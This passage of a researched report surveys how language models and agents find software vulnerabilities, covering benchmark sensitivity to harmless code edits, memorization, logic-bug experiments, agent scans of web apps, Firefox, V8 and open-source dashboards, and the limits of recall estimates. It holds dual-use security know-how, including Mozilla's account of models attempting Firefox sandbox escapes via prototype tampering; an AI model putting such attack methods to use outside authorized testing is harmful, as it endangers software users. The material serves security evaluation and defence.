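In C, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3% for GPT-4o, 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 29.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are relative changes, so a 29.1% fall would reduce an accuracy of 60% to about 43%. In C++, Gemini's accuracy fell by 31.5%, while GPT-4o's rose by 6.7%, mainly because it had started low on one group of functions.

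Some kinds of edit affected every model, while others affected almost none. When an edit changed a verdict, it usually did so in the direction Wu and colleagues intended. This suggests that the models were influenced by the wording, since random confusion would have produced errors in both directions. A model's accuracy on the original code did not predict how consistent its verdicts would be after the edits.

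A steady score doesn't prove that a model understands vulnerabilities either. UniXcoder, which Wu and colleagues had fine-tuned on BigVul, had the best score on the original functions, and its score fell by only 2.5% in C and 6.9% in C++. Yet in Li and colleagues' experiment, a UniXcoder model trained on BigVul did little better than guessing on BenchVul. UniXcoder may rely on patterns particular to BigVul that the edits left unchanged.

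The averages combine all weakness classes, so they can't show whether wording matters more for some classes than for others. Testing this would require making the same edits to code from each class and reporting recall and false positives separately for each class.

### Open-source and commercial code

A model may also recognize the specific code. Open-source projects, their security advisories and their fixes are published online, and a model trained on them can recall that a certain function was vulnerable without understanding the flaw.

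*Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect by comparing models' results on public code with their results on code they couldn't have seen. The public set has 100 known vulnerabilities from open-source Java projects. The private set has 35 from Teamscale, a commercial program of 1.7 million lines whose security bugs never received CVE records.

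For each vulnerability, each model received all the files that the developers later changed to fix it, and had to name the methods that needed fixing. Naming at least one of the right methods counted as finding the vulnerability. The table averages the results of five models: Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, and OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o.

| Measure | Open source | Commercial | Difference |
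|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 56% | 34% | −21 points |
| Recall | 67% | 45% | −22 points |
| F1, access control | 63% | 36% | −27 points |
| F1, injection | 55% | 39% | −16 points |

(The differences come from unrounded averages.) All five models did worse on the commercial code, and the drop in precision was statistically significant for four of them. Access control was the easier of the two classes in the open-source code but slightly the harder in Teamscale.

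The 27-point fall on access control flaws is weak evidence that models had memorized such flaws and can't find new ones, because the two sets contain different things under that name. All 46 open-source cases are path traversal, which Dozono and colleagues count as access control because it involves reaching forbidden files. In this report's terms, it is a data-flow weakness. The 25 commercial cases have no CWE numbers and may include missing permission checks. If they do, part of the fall comes from comparing an easier kind of flaw with a harder one. For injection, the commercial set has only 10 cases, too few for a reliable comparison. Gemini found one of them and GPT-4o found seven, and GPT-4o's F1 on injection was slightly higher on the commercial set than on open-source code.

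The overall fall may have other causes. Teamscale is a single program from one team, and its flaws could be harder to find.

A second comparison, by date, was inconclusive. All the models had a lower F1 on the 19 open-source vulnerabilities with CVE records from 2023 or later than on the 81 older ones, but only GPT-4o and o3-mini had a statistically significant decline on any measure. The split is also a poor test of whether the models had memorized the older cases. Only one of the 19 records dates from 2024, and the models' training data ran to at least October 2023, so they could have seen many of the "new" cases. Vulnerable code is also often public for years before anyone reports the flaw.

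Memorization is therefore a plausible reason to expect lower scores on private code, perhaps by roughly 20 points. The experiment gives little evidence about which vulnerability classes benefit most from memorization. VentiVul reduces the effect of memorization by using recent vulnerabilities, but the models that Lu and Lagaisse tested found too few of them to compare classes.

### Small models and current ones

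The clearest signs of reliance on surface cues come from the smallest models. Both Huang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested only open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues argue that larger models are unlikely to escape the Semantic Trap, but they tested none. Chen and colleagues leave the question open, and their method of switching a fine-tuned model's input requires access to the model's weights.

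Larger general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 also changed their verdicts after harmless edits, so the problem isn't limited to small or fine-tuned models. Whether size helps on patched code is less clear. When GPT-5.2 read single functions in Sun and Meng's test, its recall exceeded its false positive rate by 17 points. The gap was 5 to 11 points for the small models that Huang and colleagues trained on pairs, but the two tests used different languages and code. GPT-5.2 also tended to call both the vulnerable and patched versions safe, while the small models tended to flag both.

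A model that calls both the vulnerable and the patched version of a function safe has missed the flaw, though it shows no sign of reacting to a cue in the wording. If the function doesn't include enough context, that answer may even be a reasonable guess. A model can get the same score on a patched pair because it relies on wording or because it lacks context, and only a test that supplies the context and also varies the wording can distinguish the two causes.

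All of these models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026, so the effect sizes are out of date. The link between surface cues and weakness classes is the least certain finding for current models, because almost all the class-by-class evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model tested on short artificial programs.

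## Experiments with agents on whole programs

An agent can run code, so if it flags the patched `greet` function because it contains `strcpy`, it can discover its mistake by compiling the function and passing it a long name. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026, Anthropic put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model would typically read the code until it suspected something, run the program to confirm or reject the suspicion, add debugging code if that helped, and start again.

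Running a program shows what it does, but not always whether that behavior is a bug. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe two similar test failures. Their agent found that a NumPy function for sampling the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, which that distribution never produces, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix. It also found that a python-dateutil function returns some Easter dates that aren't Sundays. The maintainers rejected that report because those dates are intended when the function uses the Julian calendar. Of 50 reports that the researchers checked by hand, 56% described real bugs.

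### Logic bugs with and without the rule

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2, 2026) measures how much a model's success at finding logic bugs depends on knowing the rule that a program breaks. A logic bug violates one of a program's rules, or invariants, which developers often leave unwritten. Such bugs seldom cause the crashes that automated tools detect.

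*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment for which researchers collected 21 bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database engine SQLite, eight from the PNG image library image-png, and four from compression libraries (three from Zstandard and one from Brotli).

The model received the unpatched source code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. After the run, the researchers gave those inputs to both the unpatched and the patched program. If an input produced a different output or return value in the two versions, the bug counted as rediscovered. This check requires the patched program, which a reviewer of unpatched code doesn't have.

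In the blind trials, the model had to work out the invariant from the code. In the informed trials, the researchers supplied it. They compared four methods:

- In agentic code review, the model investigates the code as an agent, much as Mythos Preview did.
- In an informal correctness proof, the model argues step by step that the code obeys a rule. A step that fails points to a possible bug.
- In fuzzing, the model helps a fuzzer generate test inputs.
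- Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, like x in an equation, and calculates which values would lead to a chosen outcome.

The researchers ran each method three times per bug with Claude Mythos 5, and one success in three was enough.

| Method | Bugs found, blind | Bugs found, informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
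| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

Symbolic execution needs a definite outcome to search for, and a fuzzer needs some sign that an input has caused a failure. In the blind trials, the model had to infer the rule before it could provide either. Both methods still did poorly when the model knew the rule. In the informed trials of symbolic execution, for example, the model found 13 bugs just by reading the code, but the engine confirmed only two of them.

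Fuzzing did much better in tests of CODE-AUGUR, which writes a model's invariants into the source code as assertions. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* reports that CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than leading agents on two benchmarks. The kind of bug may explain the difference. An assertion that bounds an integer is easy to write and helps expose memory errors, but one that checks whether a query returns the correct rows is almost as hard to write as the database itself.

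### Separating the rule from other obstacles

The blind and informed trials used the same model, code and bugs, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of knowing the rule. Agentic review missed 10 bugs in the blind trials but only one in the informed trials, so knowing the rule must have helped it find at least 9 of those 10. A shift this one-sided would occur by chance at most about 1% of the time. With informal proofs, the model missed 13 bugs in the blind trials and found all 13 when it knew the rule.

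The model could therefore follow the code and construct a suitable input for nearly every bug, but in about half the cases it lacked information about what the code should do. This supports the view that unwritten rules make flaws hard to find, and does so more directly than a comparison between weakness classes, which differ in many other ways.

But when the researchers told the model a rule, they also told it which of the program's many rules to check. This narrows the search even if the model already knew the rule. Giving the model a list of 50 rules, only one of them broken, would separate the two effects, as would pointing it to the right function without stating the rule.

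A smaller test, *Will It Mythos?* (2026), from the blog "I've done some things", also combines the hints. It uses nine bugs, each of which several models can identify when told exactly where to look and what to look for. This shows that the models can understand the bugs, but it doesn't show whether the location or the description helps more.

The experiment also includes no memory-safety weaknesses for comparison. If a hint such as "this buffer must hold the whole name" raised recall on buffer overflows just as much, the gain would come from a narrower search, because the model can already apply that rule without being given it. The prediction that a written rule helps most with missing authorization therefore remains untested.

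None of the four projects is an application with user accounts, so the bugs probably don't include missing ownership checks. The rules of a compression library are easier to guess than an access policy, since anyone can infer that decompressing a file should restore the original. Blind recall could be lower than 11 of 21 for bugs that break unusual access rules.

Even for bugs like these, 11 of 21 is a rough estimate, with an exact 95% interval of 30% to 74%. It also overstates what a single review would find, because it counts any success in three runs. If each of the 11 bugs turned up only once, the average run found fewer than four. The score doesn't measure precision, because inputs that revealed nothing didn't lower it. The researchers also assumed, plausibly, that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the rule, but the scoring didn't test this.

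### Newer models and memorized bugs

The researchers then ran agentic review with nine models, without supplying the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) found 1 of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) found 5, and Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) found 15.

Models have therefore quickly become better at inferring unwritten rules, and results from 2025 are a poor guide to what the best models now miss. The rise from 1 bug found to 15 is far too large to be chance. The rise from 11 with Mythos 5 to 15 with Mythos 5.2 is less certain. If the newer model found the same 11 bugs and four more, an exact test gives a 12.5% probability of a difference that large by chance. Mythos 5.2 still missed 6 bugs in three attempts at each.

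All 21 bugs were public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. To check, the researchers asked each model about every bug without showing it the source code. A model that describes a bug correctly without the code has probably memorized it. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorized the bug, because the model may still recognize the faulty code when shown it. Newer models may also have been trained on descriptions of more of the bugs, since some became public as late as 2026.

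Memorization is a less likely explanation for the gap between blind and informed trials, because both used the same model, though stating the rule could still help the model recall a published fix. The best evidence that models can find logic bugs without such memories is a separate round of testing, in which the researchers found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, the hardware security project Caliptra and the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside the operating system's core.

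### Claude Code and Codex on web applications

An older experiment makes it easier to compare weakness classes. In Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), researchers ran two coding agents on 11 open-source Python web applications totaling more than 800,000 lines of code. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4 and Codex used o4-mini, both far behind the models of December 2026.

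The researchers asked about one weakness class at a time. They told the agent that someone had reported "several" flaws of that class in the application and asked it to find them all. That wording makes false alarms more likely in applications that have no such flaws. The researchers then checked all 445 reports by hand and tested most of the authorization findings on a running program.

| Weakness class | Claude Code: real flaws / reports | Precision | Codex: real flaws / reports | Precision |
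|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDOR | 13 / 59 | 22% | 0 / 5 | 0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 / 74 | 16% | 0 / 28 | 0% |
| Path traversal | 5 / 36 | 14% | 8 / 17 | 47% |
| Server-side request forgery | 8 / 65 | 12% | 8 / 23 | 35% |
| Authentication bypass | 6 / 58 | 10% | 5 / 37 | 14% |
| SQL injection | 2 / 38 | 5% | 0 / 5 | 0% |
| All classes | 46 / 330 | 14% | 21 / 115 | 18% |

The precision figures are the ones that Semgrep calls true positive rates. Semgrep acknowledges that it couldn't measure how many flaws the agents missed.

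Claude Code's ranking has IDOR at the top and SQL injection at the bottom, which looks like the reverse of the benchmarks in which injection came first. Those benchmarks used other measures and contained many vulnerable samples, whereas mature web applications probably contain few SQL injections because they usually rely on frameworks that keep input separate from database commands.

Differences in how common each class of flaw is can alone produce a large gap in precision. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the flaws in every class and wrongly flags 4% of sound code. In an application with 1,000 database queries, 2 of them vulnerable, it would find an average of 1.6 real flaws and raise about 40 false alarms, a precision of 4%. In an application with 1,000 request handlers, 20 of which lack an ownership check, its precision would be 29%.

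The lead on IDOR also depends on a single application, where Semgrep mentions that all 10 of Claude Code's IDOR reports were correct. In the other ten applications, 3 of 49 were correct, or 6%, about the same as for SQL injection. The table is therefore poor evidence that Claude Code handles missing checks better than data flows. Semgrep draws roughly that conclusion, partly from the agents' explanations, which often failed to follow data between the server and the browser or missed code that had already made the input safe.

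Comparing the two agents' results gives a minimum number of flaws that each missed. Claude Code found 13 real IDORs and Codex found none, so Codex missed at least 13. Codex also missed at least 12 cross-site scripting flaws, and Claude Code missed at least 3 path traversal flaws. The two agents did best on different classes.

The wording of the request also affected the results. The researchers ran Claude Code's general security review command on three of the applications, and it reported only one flaw, a case of cross-site scripting. The command is meant for reviewing code changes rather than whole applications, which may account for some of the difference.

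### Recall on missing ownership checks

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026) measured recall, though only on IDOR. The test covered four codebases with 144 real flaws that human reviewers had confirmed. With a standard prompt, Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall, at 38.2%, and a precision of 76.5%. It therefore missed about three out of five flaws, but most of its reports were correct, whereas a year earlier most of the reports had been wrong.

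Claude Mythos found only 20 of the 144 flaws (13.9%), but it ran inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored it by a different method. Some of the other percentages, including 29.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra, don't correspond to a whole number of flaws out of 144, so Semgrep may have scored those runs against a different total. Small differences between the models therefore mean little.

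The harness, the software that selects code for the model and manages its steps, affected results more than the choice of model did. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses, and the highest recall with a specialized harness was 72.2%. Semgrep sells one of these harnesses. Another vendor, Hacktron, similarly reports that GPT-5.5 scored 89% in its own harness and 49% in Codex on the same set of known flaws.

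According to SC Media UK, Semgrep's harness first lists an application's endpoints, the addresses that accept requests, and then directs the model to each one. The list suits missing-protection weaknesses particularly well because it gives the model a definite set of places where a check might be missing. Part of the low recall in ordinary set-ups may therefore come from the model never looking in the right place, rather than from not knowing the rule. Testing the same harness on SQL injection would show whether the list helps with finding missing checks in particular.

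### Different findings from the same model

An agent can also return different findings when it repeats the same task. In 2025, Semgrep ran the IDOR prompt three times on each of three applications. On one of them, Claude Code reported 3, 6 and then 11 findings, which overlapped only partly. On another, only one of the three runs reported that the search function lacked an authorization check.

Semgrep attributes the variation between runs to how agents summarize what they have read. An agent working through a large codebase does this to save space, and it can lose details such as a function's name or a shared authorization class. Semgrep didn't test this explanation. Randomness in the model's choice of words can also make two runs start with different files. If either cause is right, detection should vary most for flaws that depend on several distant pieces of code, but three runs on one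 weakness class aren't enough to show that.

More recent models don't find all the vulnerabilities in a codebase in one pass either. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities and exchange findings on a forum. The agents kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate for a long time. If the first pass had found nearly everything, the rate would have fallen.

Repeating a search helps only with flaws that the model sometimes finds. If each run has a one-in-three chance of finding a flaw, three independent runs have a 70% chance. The security company Vidoc Security describes a networking bug in the operating system OpenBSD that GPT-5.4 missed in every run, although Claude Opus 4.6 found it every time. Three clean reports from GPT-5.4 would have been no stronger evidence of the bug's absence than one report.

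### Three models with one finding in common

In November 2026, the security company Echo compared Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model GLM-5.3 on two Java libraries and one JavaScript package. *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026), which is Echo's press release, reports 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 (83%) were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. Echo has a commercial interest in this result because it sells a product that runs several models.

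The three models originally reported 446 findings. Mitchell (2026) explains in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that Echo removed duplicates, unreachable code, documented behavior and false positives. Eight of the original findings had come from all three models, but the filtering removed seven of them, so agreement between models evidently doesn't prove that a flaw is real.

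Low overlap also does not prove low recall by itself. Suppose a program has 10 real flaws, and three models each find all 10 and add 30 false alarms that the others do not raise. The combined list has 100 entries, and the models agree on only 10% of them, although each has found every real flaw. The same caution applies to an August 2026 report from the vendor Contrast Security, *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026), in which AI tools for application security agreed on only 5% of their findings.

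The models rated 55 of the 121 issues High or Critical, and Echo tried to exploit all 55. Smith (2026) reports in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* that 31 were as serious as claimed, 11 did less damage, and 13 didn't work. Only one issue appears on all three models' lists, so at least 30 of the 31 confirmed severe flaws are missing from at least one list.

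This also limits the average recall to 57%. That figure assumes that the 31 include the one issue all three models found and the 20 that two models found, which would give 3 + 40 + 10 = 53 detections out of a possible 93. Any severe flaw that all three models missed would lower it. One weakness in the evidence is that GLM-5.3 wrote the exploits for every model's findings, including its own.

A rougher estimate uses all 121 issues. If each model independently finds a share p of the real flaws, the ratio of flaws found by exactly two models to flaws found by exactly one should be p/(1 − p). Here that ratio is 20/100, so p is one in six. The three projects would then contain about 287 flaws, including about 166 that no model found.

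The result is very sensitive to false alarms. If 60 of the 100 issues found by a single model weren't real, p would double to one in three. The calculation also assumes all flaws are equally easy to find. p would look too high if the models all noticed the same easy flaws, and too low if they searched different parts of the code.

In Echo's findings, only Mythos reported that a 512-byte input could crash a service that used one of the libraries. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for a different kind of attack, so neither miss shows that the model was unable to recognize the flaw.

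Each model ran only once per project, so Echo's comparison mixes differences between models with differences between runs. Even two runs of Mythos might have overlapped very little. Running each model three times and comparing the overlap within and between models would separate the two kinds of difference.

*LLM Code Reviews* finds more agreement between models in a test limited to confirmed defects, not all of them security flaws. Of the 154 defects, 87 (56.5%) were each found by only one model, compared with 83% for Echo. The difference is consistent with unconfirmed reports causing some of the disagreement, though the two tests also used different code and models. No model found more than about 64% of the defects. Adding a second model from a different company raised coverage from 33.6% to 57.1%.

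Echo's published totals aren't broken down by weakness class, so they can't show whether the models tend to miss different kinds of flaw or just happened to search different places. The security consultancy SRLabs did find different strengths in its tests on two codebases. Claude was best at reasoning about a program's overall design, GLM-5 at tracing data flows and Gemma 4 at spotting suspicious patterns in individual lines. If that holds more widely, the hardest weakness class for one model may not be the hardest for another. But SRLabs recorded only which categories of flaw each model found and did not measure what share of the flaws in each category it missed.

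## Bug records from deployed systems

Software companies and open-source projects now routinely run agents on their own code, and their bug trackers list what the agents found. These records come from newer models than most benchmark scores do, and developers have fixed many of the listed bugs. However, the records don't include flaws that nobody found.

### BigSleep and Fuzzilli on V8

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google runs on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, and BigSleep is an agent based on a language model. Fuzzilli runs continuously and usually picks up new code within a few hours. BigSleep reviews new commits once a day and writes a test case for each bug it finds. Both pass their results to ClusterFuzz, which sorts crashes and files bug reports.

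From April to September 2026, the lead changed hands depending on which reports Groß counted:

| Reports counted | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 441 | 316 |
| Filed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 45 | 37 |

A report is actionable if nobody marked it as a duplicate or as intended behavior, and at least one code fix refers to it. This rule excludes 79% of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports and 53% of BigSleep's. In one case from May, ClusterFuzz filed a Fuzzilli report and closed it later that day, before any developer responded. The report was probably a duplicate that ClusterFuzz missed because the crash looked slightly different, and a fix for the other report stopped both crashes. Groß calls the final result roughly a tie.

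Only 25% of the bugs overlapped. Groß warns that this way of measuring overlap tends to underestimate it. One likely reason is that developers may fix a bug within hours of Fuzzilli finding it, before BigSleep can report it. Separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put the overlap at about 60%. Even then, many of the bugs could be found by only one of the two methods, and Groß recommends using both.

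The two tools also appear to find different kinds of problems. BigSleep at first reported many configuration and integration problems, such as a gap in the mechanism that blocks unsafe V8 settings. A fuzzer that relies on crashes to detect bugs would probably miss these. Groß considers the reports legitimate but left them out of the final comparison because they had little effect on security in practice. The figures of 45 and 37 therefore mostly compare the tools on the kind of bug that fuzzers are built to find.

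### Firefox

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a larger set of bugs. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Across all releases that month, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

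Mozilla doesn't sort the 271 bugs by weakness class, but it published 12 reports as a sample. At least five describe a use after free, and two of those depend on a race condition. One of the five had been in Firefox's code for 20 years. It occurred when one operation held a pointer into a table while a second operation reorganized the table and freed the memory behind the pointer. Fuzzers had missed another of the 12 bugs for years, though a tiny web page is enough to trigger it. The page contains an HTML table with more than 65,535 rows, which overflows a 16-bit field.

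Two of the 12 bugs are flaws in security protections rather than memory errors. In one, a compromised web page process could send any image to Firefox's privileged main process for decoding, which would be dangerous if the decoder also had a flaw. In the other, the checks on data leaving a sandbox were incomplete. Mozilla calls its selection "somewhat arbitrary", so the sample can't be used to estimate how common each class is among the 271.

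The use-after-free bugs are still informative, because Li and colleagues' small fine-tuned model did worst on this class, even with all the relevant code in view. An agent that can run the browser finds such bugs in real code, as one would expect, since they are hard to notice but easy to confirm. Mozilla's earlier attempts, in which models only read the code, produced too many false positives to be practical. But those attempts also used much weaker models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running the code.

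Mozilla's logs also contain failed attacks. The models often tried to escape the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared objects from which other JavaScript objects inherit their behavior. Outside researchers had succeeded this way before, and Mozilla had responded by freezing the prototypes. The models found no new bugs of this kind because that defense worked, and Mozilla could tell this only from the logs of their attempts.

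### Scans of open-source projects

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software. By November 2, 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, some of them without outside review, and knew of 629 that had been patched.

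The dashboard gives a weakness class only after the disclosure period ends. Of the 95 CVE records it listed, about two-thirds were memory-safety weaknesses:

| Family | CVE records | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 65 | 45 out-of-bounds writes, 15 uses after free |
| Data flow | 9 | 3 query injections, 2 path traversals |
| Certificate and signature checks | 7 | 4 failures to verify authenticity |
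| Authentication and authorization | 5 | 3 authentication bypasses, 2 authorization flaws |
| Weak cryptography | 2 | |
| Other | 7 | 2 integer errors |

The choice of projects explains much of this. Most of the records come from programs in C and C++, such as Wireshark, FreeRDP and LibreOffice. Of the 15 from projects in PHP, JavaScript, Ruby, Java or Go, eight are data-flow weaknesses, four concern authentication or authorization, and none is a memory-safety weakness. The models did find missing and faulty access checks, but Anthropic's public records cover few programs where such flaws are typical.

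The 94.2% also needs careful interpretation because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. It also covers only the findings that the firms reviewed, and Anthropic sends them the critical and high-severity ones first. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares an earlier version of the records with maintainers' own judgments. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity also reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received five findings, of which three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

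The maintainer of radare2, a program for analyzing compiled software, gives a more favorable account in *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026). pancake signed up for a free scanning service that Anthropic had launched in October and received 372 reports two weeks later. The reports came with crash logs from AddressSanitizer, a memory checker, and inputs that reproduced the bugs. pancake was able to test every report and noticed no false positives.

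The reports covered command injection, path traversal, information leaks, logic flaws and authentication bypasses as well as memory errors. One showed that a patch file could run shell commands even when radare2's sandbox option was on. No memory checker would detect that flaw, but the sandbox option forbids such commands, so a test can confirm the flaw by running one. pancake doesn't say how many reports fell into each class. The patches that came with the reports were less reliable than the reports, often fixing a symptom or leaving similar bugs in nearby code.

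### The 493 issues in 25 projects

*Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* (Rohlf, 2026) describes a search for code that attackers can reach but that the program doesn't need to expose. Closing off that code makes any unknown flaws in it harder to exploit, without anyone having to find them first. The figure of 493 flaws in 25 open-source projects, which circulated in October 2026, comes from this search and does not refer to vulnerabilities of the usual kind.

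Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* that Claude examined more than five million lines of code and listed over 17,000 configuration options. It found 162 combinations of security settings that the software accepted without a warning. In 94 of these, one setting turned off a protection that another was supposed to provide. In one conflict, which was 21 years old, the first setting required every client to present a certificate, and the second, meant only to delay that check, disabled it. With both settings on, a server meant to accept only trusted clients would have accepted anyone.

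This conflict resembles a missing-protection weakness, since the program skips a check it should make. It is easier to judge than a missing ownership check, because the administrator set the rule by choosing the first setting. The search also explicitly targeted this kind of problem. The 493 issues are good evidence that Claude can find absent protections when directed to look for them and when the program's settings define what should happen. They don't show how many it would report in an open-ended search for vulnerabilities.

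### Selection by ease of confirmation

Developers who run these systems want proof before they spend time on a report, and proof is easier to get for some weakness classes than for others. The security company Netskope applied the strictest rule in *When Mythos Owns The Loop* (2026), which used Mythos Preview to search the open-source C and C++ libraries in the company's products. A bug counted only if an input crashed the library under AddressSanitizer and a second copy of the model reproduced the crash in a clean environment. Seventeen bugs met this standard. Netskope's reason for the rule was that a model can write a flawless analysis of a bug that doesn't exist.

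Under such a rule, a missing authorization check could never count, however well the model explained it. Mozilla's system is less restrictive but also favors bugs that cause crashes. Mozilla built it on its fuzzing tools and has the model produce a test case for each bug. It bases its high severity rating on crash symptoms such as those AddressSanitizer reports. In V8, both tools' reports go through a system designed to sort crashes.

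So these developers did favor flaws that a tool could confirm, and Netskope excluded all other flaws from its library search. It is less clear whether this is the main reason memory-safety weaknesses dominate the public records, because the developers also chose mostly C and C++ code. The two causes are related. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says that the service behind the radare2 reports selects projects by criteria similar to those of OSS-Fuzz, an existing fuzzing service, and gives libraries that process untrusted input as an example. Such libraries are often written in C or C++.

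Some bug reports are published without a crash. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QRHVDRQ1* describes a buffer overflow in the processor emulator Unicorn that a model found by reading the code and that nobody had yet reproduced. Anthropic's researchers also found the logic bugs in macOS and the Rust compiler without a general-purpose oracle.

A simple example shows how large the selection effect could be. Suppose a codebase contains 100 memory-safety weaknesses and 100 missing authorization checks, and a model notices half of each. The developers can confirm 90% of the memory-safety findings but only 20% of the others, and they publish only what they can confirm. The number published for each class is

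flaws × recall × share confirmed

which gives 100 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 memory-safety weaknesses and 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 missing checks. Memory safety then makes up 82% of the published record, although the model was equally good at both. Even if it had noticed every missing check, the record would show only 20.

The same record could also have other causes. In each row below, the developers publish 45 memory-safety weaknesses and about 10 missing checks:

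| Why fewer missing checks appear | Missing checks in the code | Recall | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are harder to confirm | 100 | 50% | 20% |
| The model overlooks more of them | 100 | 11% | 90% |
| The code contains fewer of them | 22 | 50% | 90% |

Telling these apart also requires the unpublished findings, including the class of each and the reason it was rejected. Netskope keeps such a list. The model produced more than 40 hypotheses about memory corruption in two of its Windows drivers, and nine led to repeatable crashes. Three of the rejected hypotheses became promising again when Netskope widened the search from attacks by ordinary users to include those by a local administrator. A rejected hypothesis can therefore be correct about the code and fail only because the attacker lacks some privilege.

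Some memory errors are also easier to confirm than others, which can skew the records. In one of the nine, the driver read past the end of a buffer, but the first attempt caused no crash because the system had rounded the buffer up to a full page of memory and the extra reads landed in the padding. The model found this with a debugger and changed the size of its input. A double free that depended on the timing of two threads took three attempts over three days, with about 3,800 model turns in the last one. A team with less time would have recorded bugs like the buffer over-read more often than bugs like the double free.

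The public records also reflect which findings human reviewers reached first. *Using LLMs to secure source code* (Anthropic, 2026) says that finding flaws is easy to run in parallel and that verification, triage and patching are now the bottleneck. Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates on Anthropic's dashboard.

### Why the records give no recall

A bug tracker records how many flaws a search found, but not how many exist. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox, which would be a recall of 90% if Firefox contained 300 flaws of the kind it was looking for, but only 10% if it contained 2,710. Mozilla says only that it has not yet found all the remaining bugs.

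A second search of the same code can reveal some of the bugs the first one missed. pancake had fuzzed radare2 for years and had fixed all the bugs from an earlier OpenAI scan in 2026 before the 372 new reports arrived. While fixing those, pancake had agents search for the same patterns elsewhere, and the list grew to roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign. If only half of the additional findings were distinct, real flaws that the scan behind the 372 reports should have caught, that scan's recall was at most 40%, even though its reports appeared to contain no false positives.

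The V8 comparison allows a similar estimate, with Fuzzilli's bugs as the test for BigSleep. If the 25% overlap is a share of all the distinct vulnerabilities, the tools had about 16 in common, and BigSleep found 43% of Fuzzilli's 37. If the true overlap is 60%, BigSleep could have found about 31 of them, or 84%. This wide range applies only to bugs that a fuzzer can find, and the calculation leaves out any vulnerability that both tools missed.

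Recall for each class is even harder to measure, because it requires knowing how many flaws of that class remain undiscovered. In classes without a good oracle, other methods are also least likely to have found the flaws a model missed. A partial remedy is to record exactly which version of the code the model searched, then count the flaws of each class that people later report in that version, though the count would still depend on what those people looked for.

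### Low benchmark scores and long bug lists

Improvements in the models partly explain how they could find hundreds of confirmed bugs in Firefox when models did no better than guessing on some benchmarks. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best results on CyberGym, an academic benchmark, rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. In CyberGym's main task, the agent receives a description of a flaw and must produce an input that triggers it, so the 85% doesn't measure the share of flaws an agent would find in an open-ended search. The increase does show rapid progress at confirming flaws by triggering them, which these systems depend on.

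The two kinds of result also measure different things. In a typical benchmark, the model must say whether a given function is vulnerable, and every wrong answer counts against it. Mozilla instead tells the model that a certain part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. If there is no bug, the search wastes some computing time, and if the model misses one, nobody records an error. An agent with 10% recall would fail a benchmark, but it would still produce an impressive list of 300 bugs from a codebase with 3,000.

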